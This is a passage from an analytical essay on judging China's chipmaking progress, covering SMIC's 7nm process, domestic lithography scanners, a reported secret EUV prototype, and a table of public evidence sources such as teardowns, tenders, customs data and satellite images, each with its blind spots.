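The technical route was also known. TSMC had already used it, and SMIC owned suitable scanners and had been working on the phone chip's process since at least early 2020. Van Gerven wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that the chip should not have come as a surprise. Many observers seem to have reasoned from what the export controls were meant to prevent, when they should have started from the equipment SMIC already had.

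### Secrecy and silence

Public claims about China's domestic immersion scanners were less reliable than the rumours. Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine* shows that SMEE's delivery date slipped from late 2021 to the end of 2023. That December, an SMEE shareholder announced the machine and its own shares rose 8%, but it then withdrew the claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough*. Yuliangsheng is understood to have delivered three scanners for testing by late 2025, though Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has officially confirmed this.

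Sceptics can also miss progress made in secret. In an article on Xizhi, written after the machine's debut in August 2025, CSIS called EUV systems "firmly out of reach" for China. If Reuters' sources are right, the Shenzhen team had already finished its prototype. CSIS may still be right about production machines, but it was assessing a widely advertised project while a more important one was secret.

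The meaning of a company's silence depends on whether the company would gain from publicity. SMIC and Huawei have reason to hide success, because publicity could bring new controls on their suppliers, so their silence is weak evidence of failure. Prinano is trying to sell machines and would gain from publishing a good overlay figure, so its silence on overlay is a worse sign.

### Where to look

Several public sources can help, but each misses something important.

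| Source | What analysts can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Teardowns | Dimensions, materials, patterning steps | Yield, the machines used, unsold chips |
| Conference papers | Defects and overlay, with test methods | Typical results, secret projects |
| Patents | Ideas a company has considered | Whether it uses them; recent work |
| Tenders | Buyer, price, delivery date | Private and secret purchases |
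| Customs data | Value and origin of imports | Exact model, final user, domestic tools |
| Hiring | Skills a project needs | Whether the work succeeds |
| Imports of mask writers and resist | Preparations for fine patterning | Stockpiles, maskless methods |
| Satellite images | Buildings, power and cooling equipment | Nearly everything indoors |

Teardowns are the strongest of these, but Abt says they cannot identify the machines that made a chip. The headline of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* nevertheless suggests that SMIC managed without Western tools, while CSIS considers it clear that SMIC used American ones. TechInsights' analysis of the Kirin 9030 Pro now covers the complete set of masks, which can show how many exposures a layer took, but not whether an ASML or an Aishengna scanner made them.

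TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that low yields will make N+3 unsuitable for large data-centre processors. The yield arithmetic makes this plausible, but it is still a forecast. If SMIC makes AI processors on N+3, analysts could test the forecast by buying several dozen and counting the blocks the maker had disabled in each.

The most useful conference papers come from customers. Micron and Kioxia would benefit from a cheap imprint tool, so their repeated complaints about defects are more credible than a rival's would be.

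Tenders give precise details about public buyers. One contract on Shanghai's government procurement site shows a university paying 4.128 million yuan for an ultrafast-laser lithography machine, with delivery within ten months. That price is too low for a production scanner. Companies' answers to stock exchange questions can be just as useful, and they cover private companies. In one, Guanshi admitted that its 40 nm masks had not reached pilot production.

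Imports of EUV resist could reveal a working Chinese EUV line, since China would have to keep buying the resist from Japan. However, patterning ten layers on 40,000 wafers a year would take only about 800 litres, which could easily go unnoticed in customs figures that cover every kind of resist. Satellite images would show a storage ring more than 100 metres around, but a building full of electron-beam machines would look like any other factory.

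Evidence from several of these sources is more convincing when the sources tend to miss different things. A secret EUV line might first show up as small but regular resist orders, and later as a phone chip whose finest wires lack the alternating widths that SAQP tends to leave. The chip alone would not prove that EUV was used, because a very well-controlled SAQP process could produce wires that look much the same.
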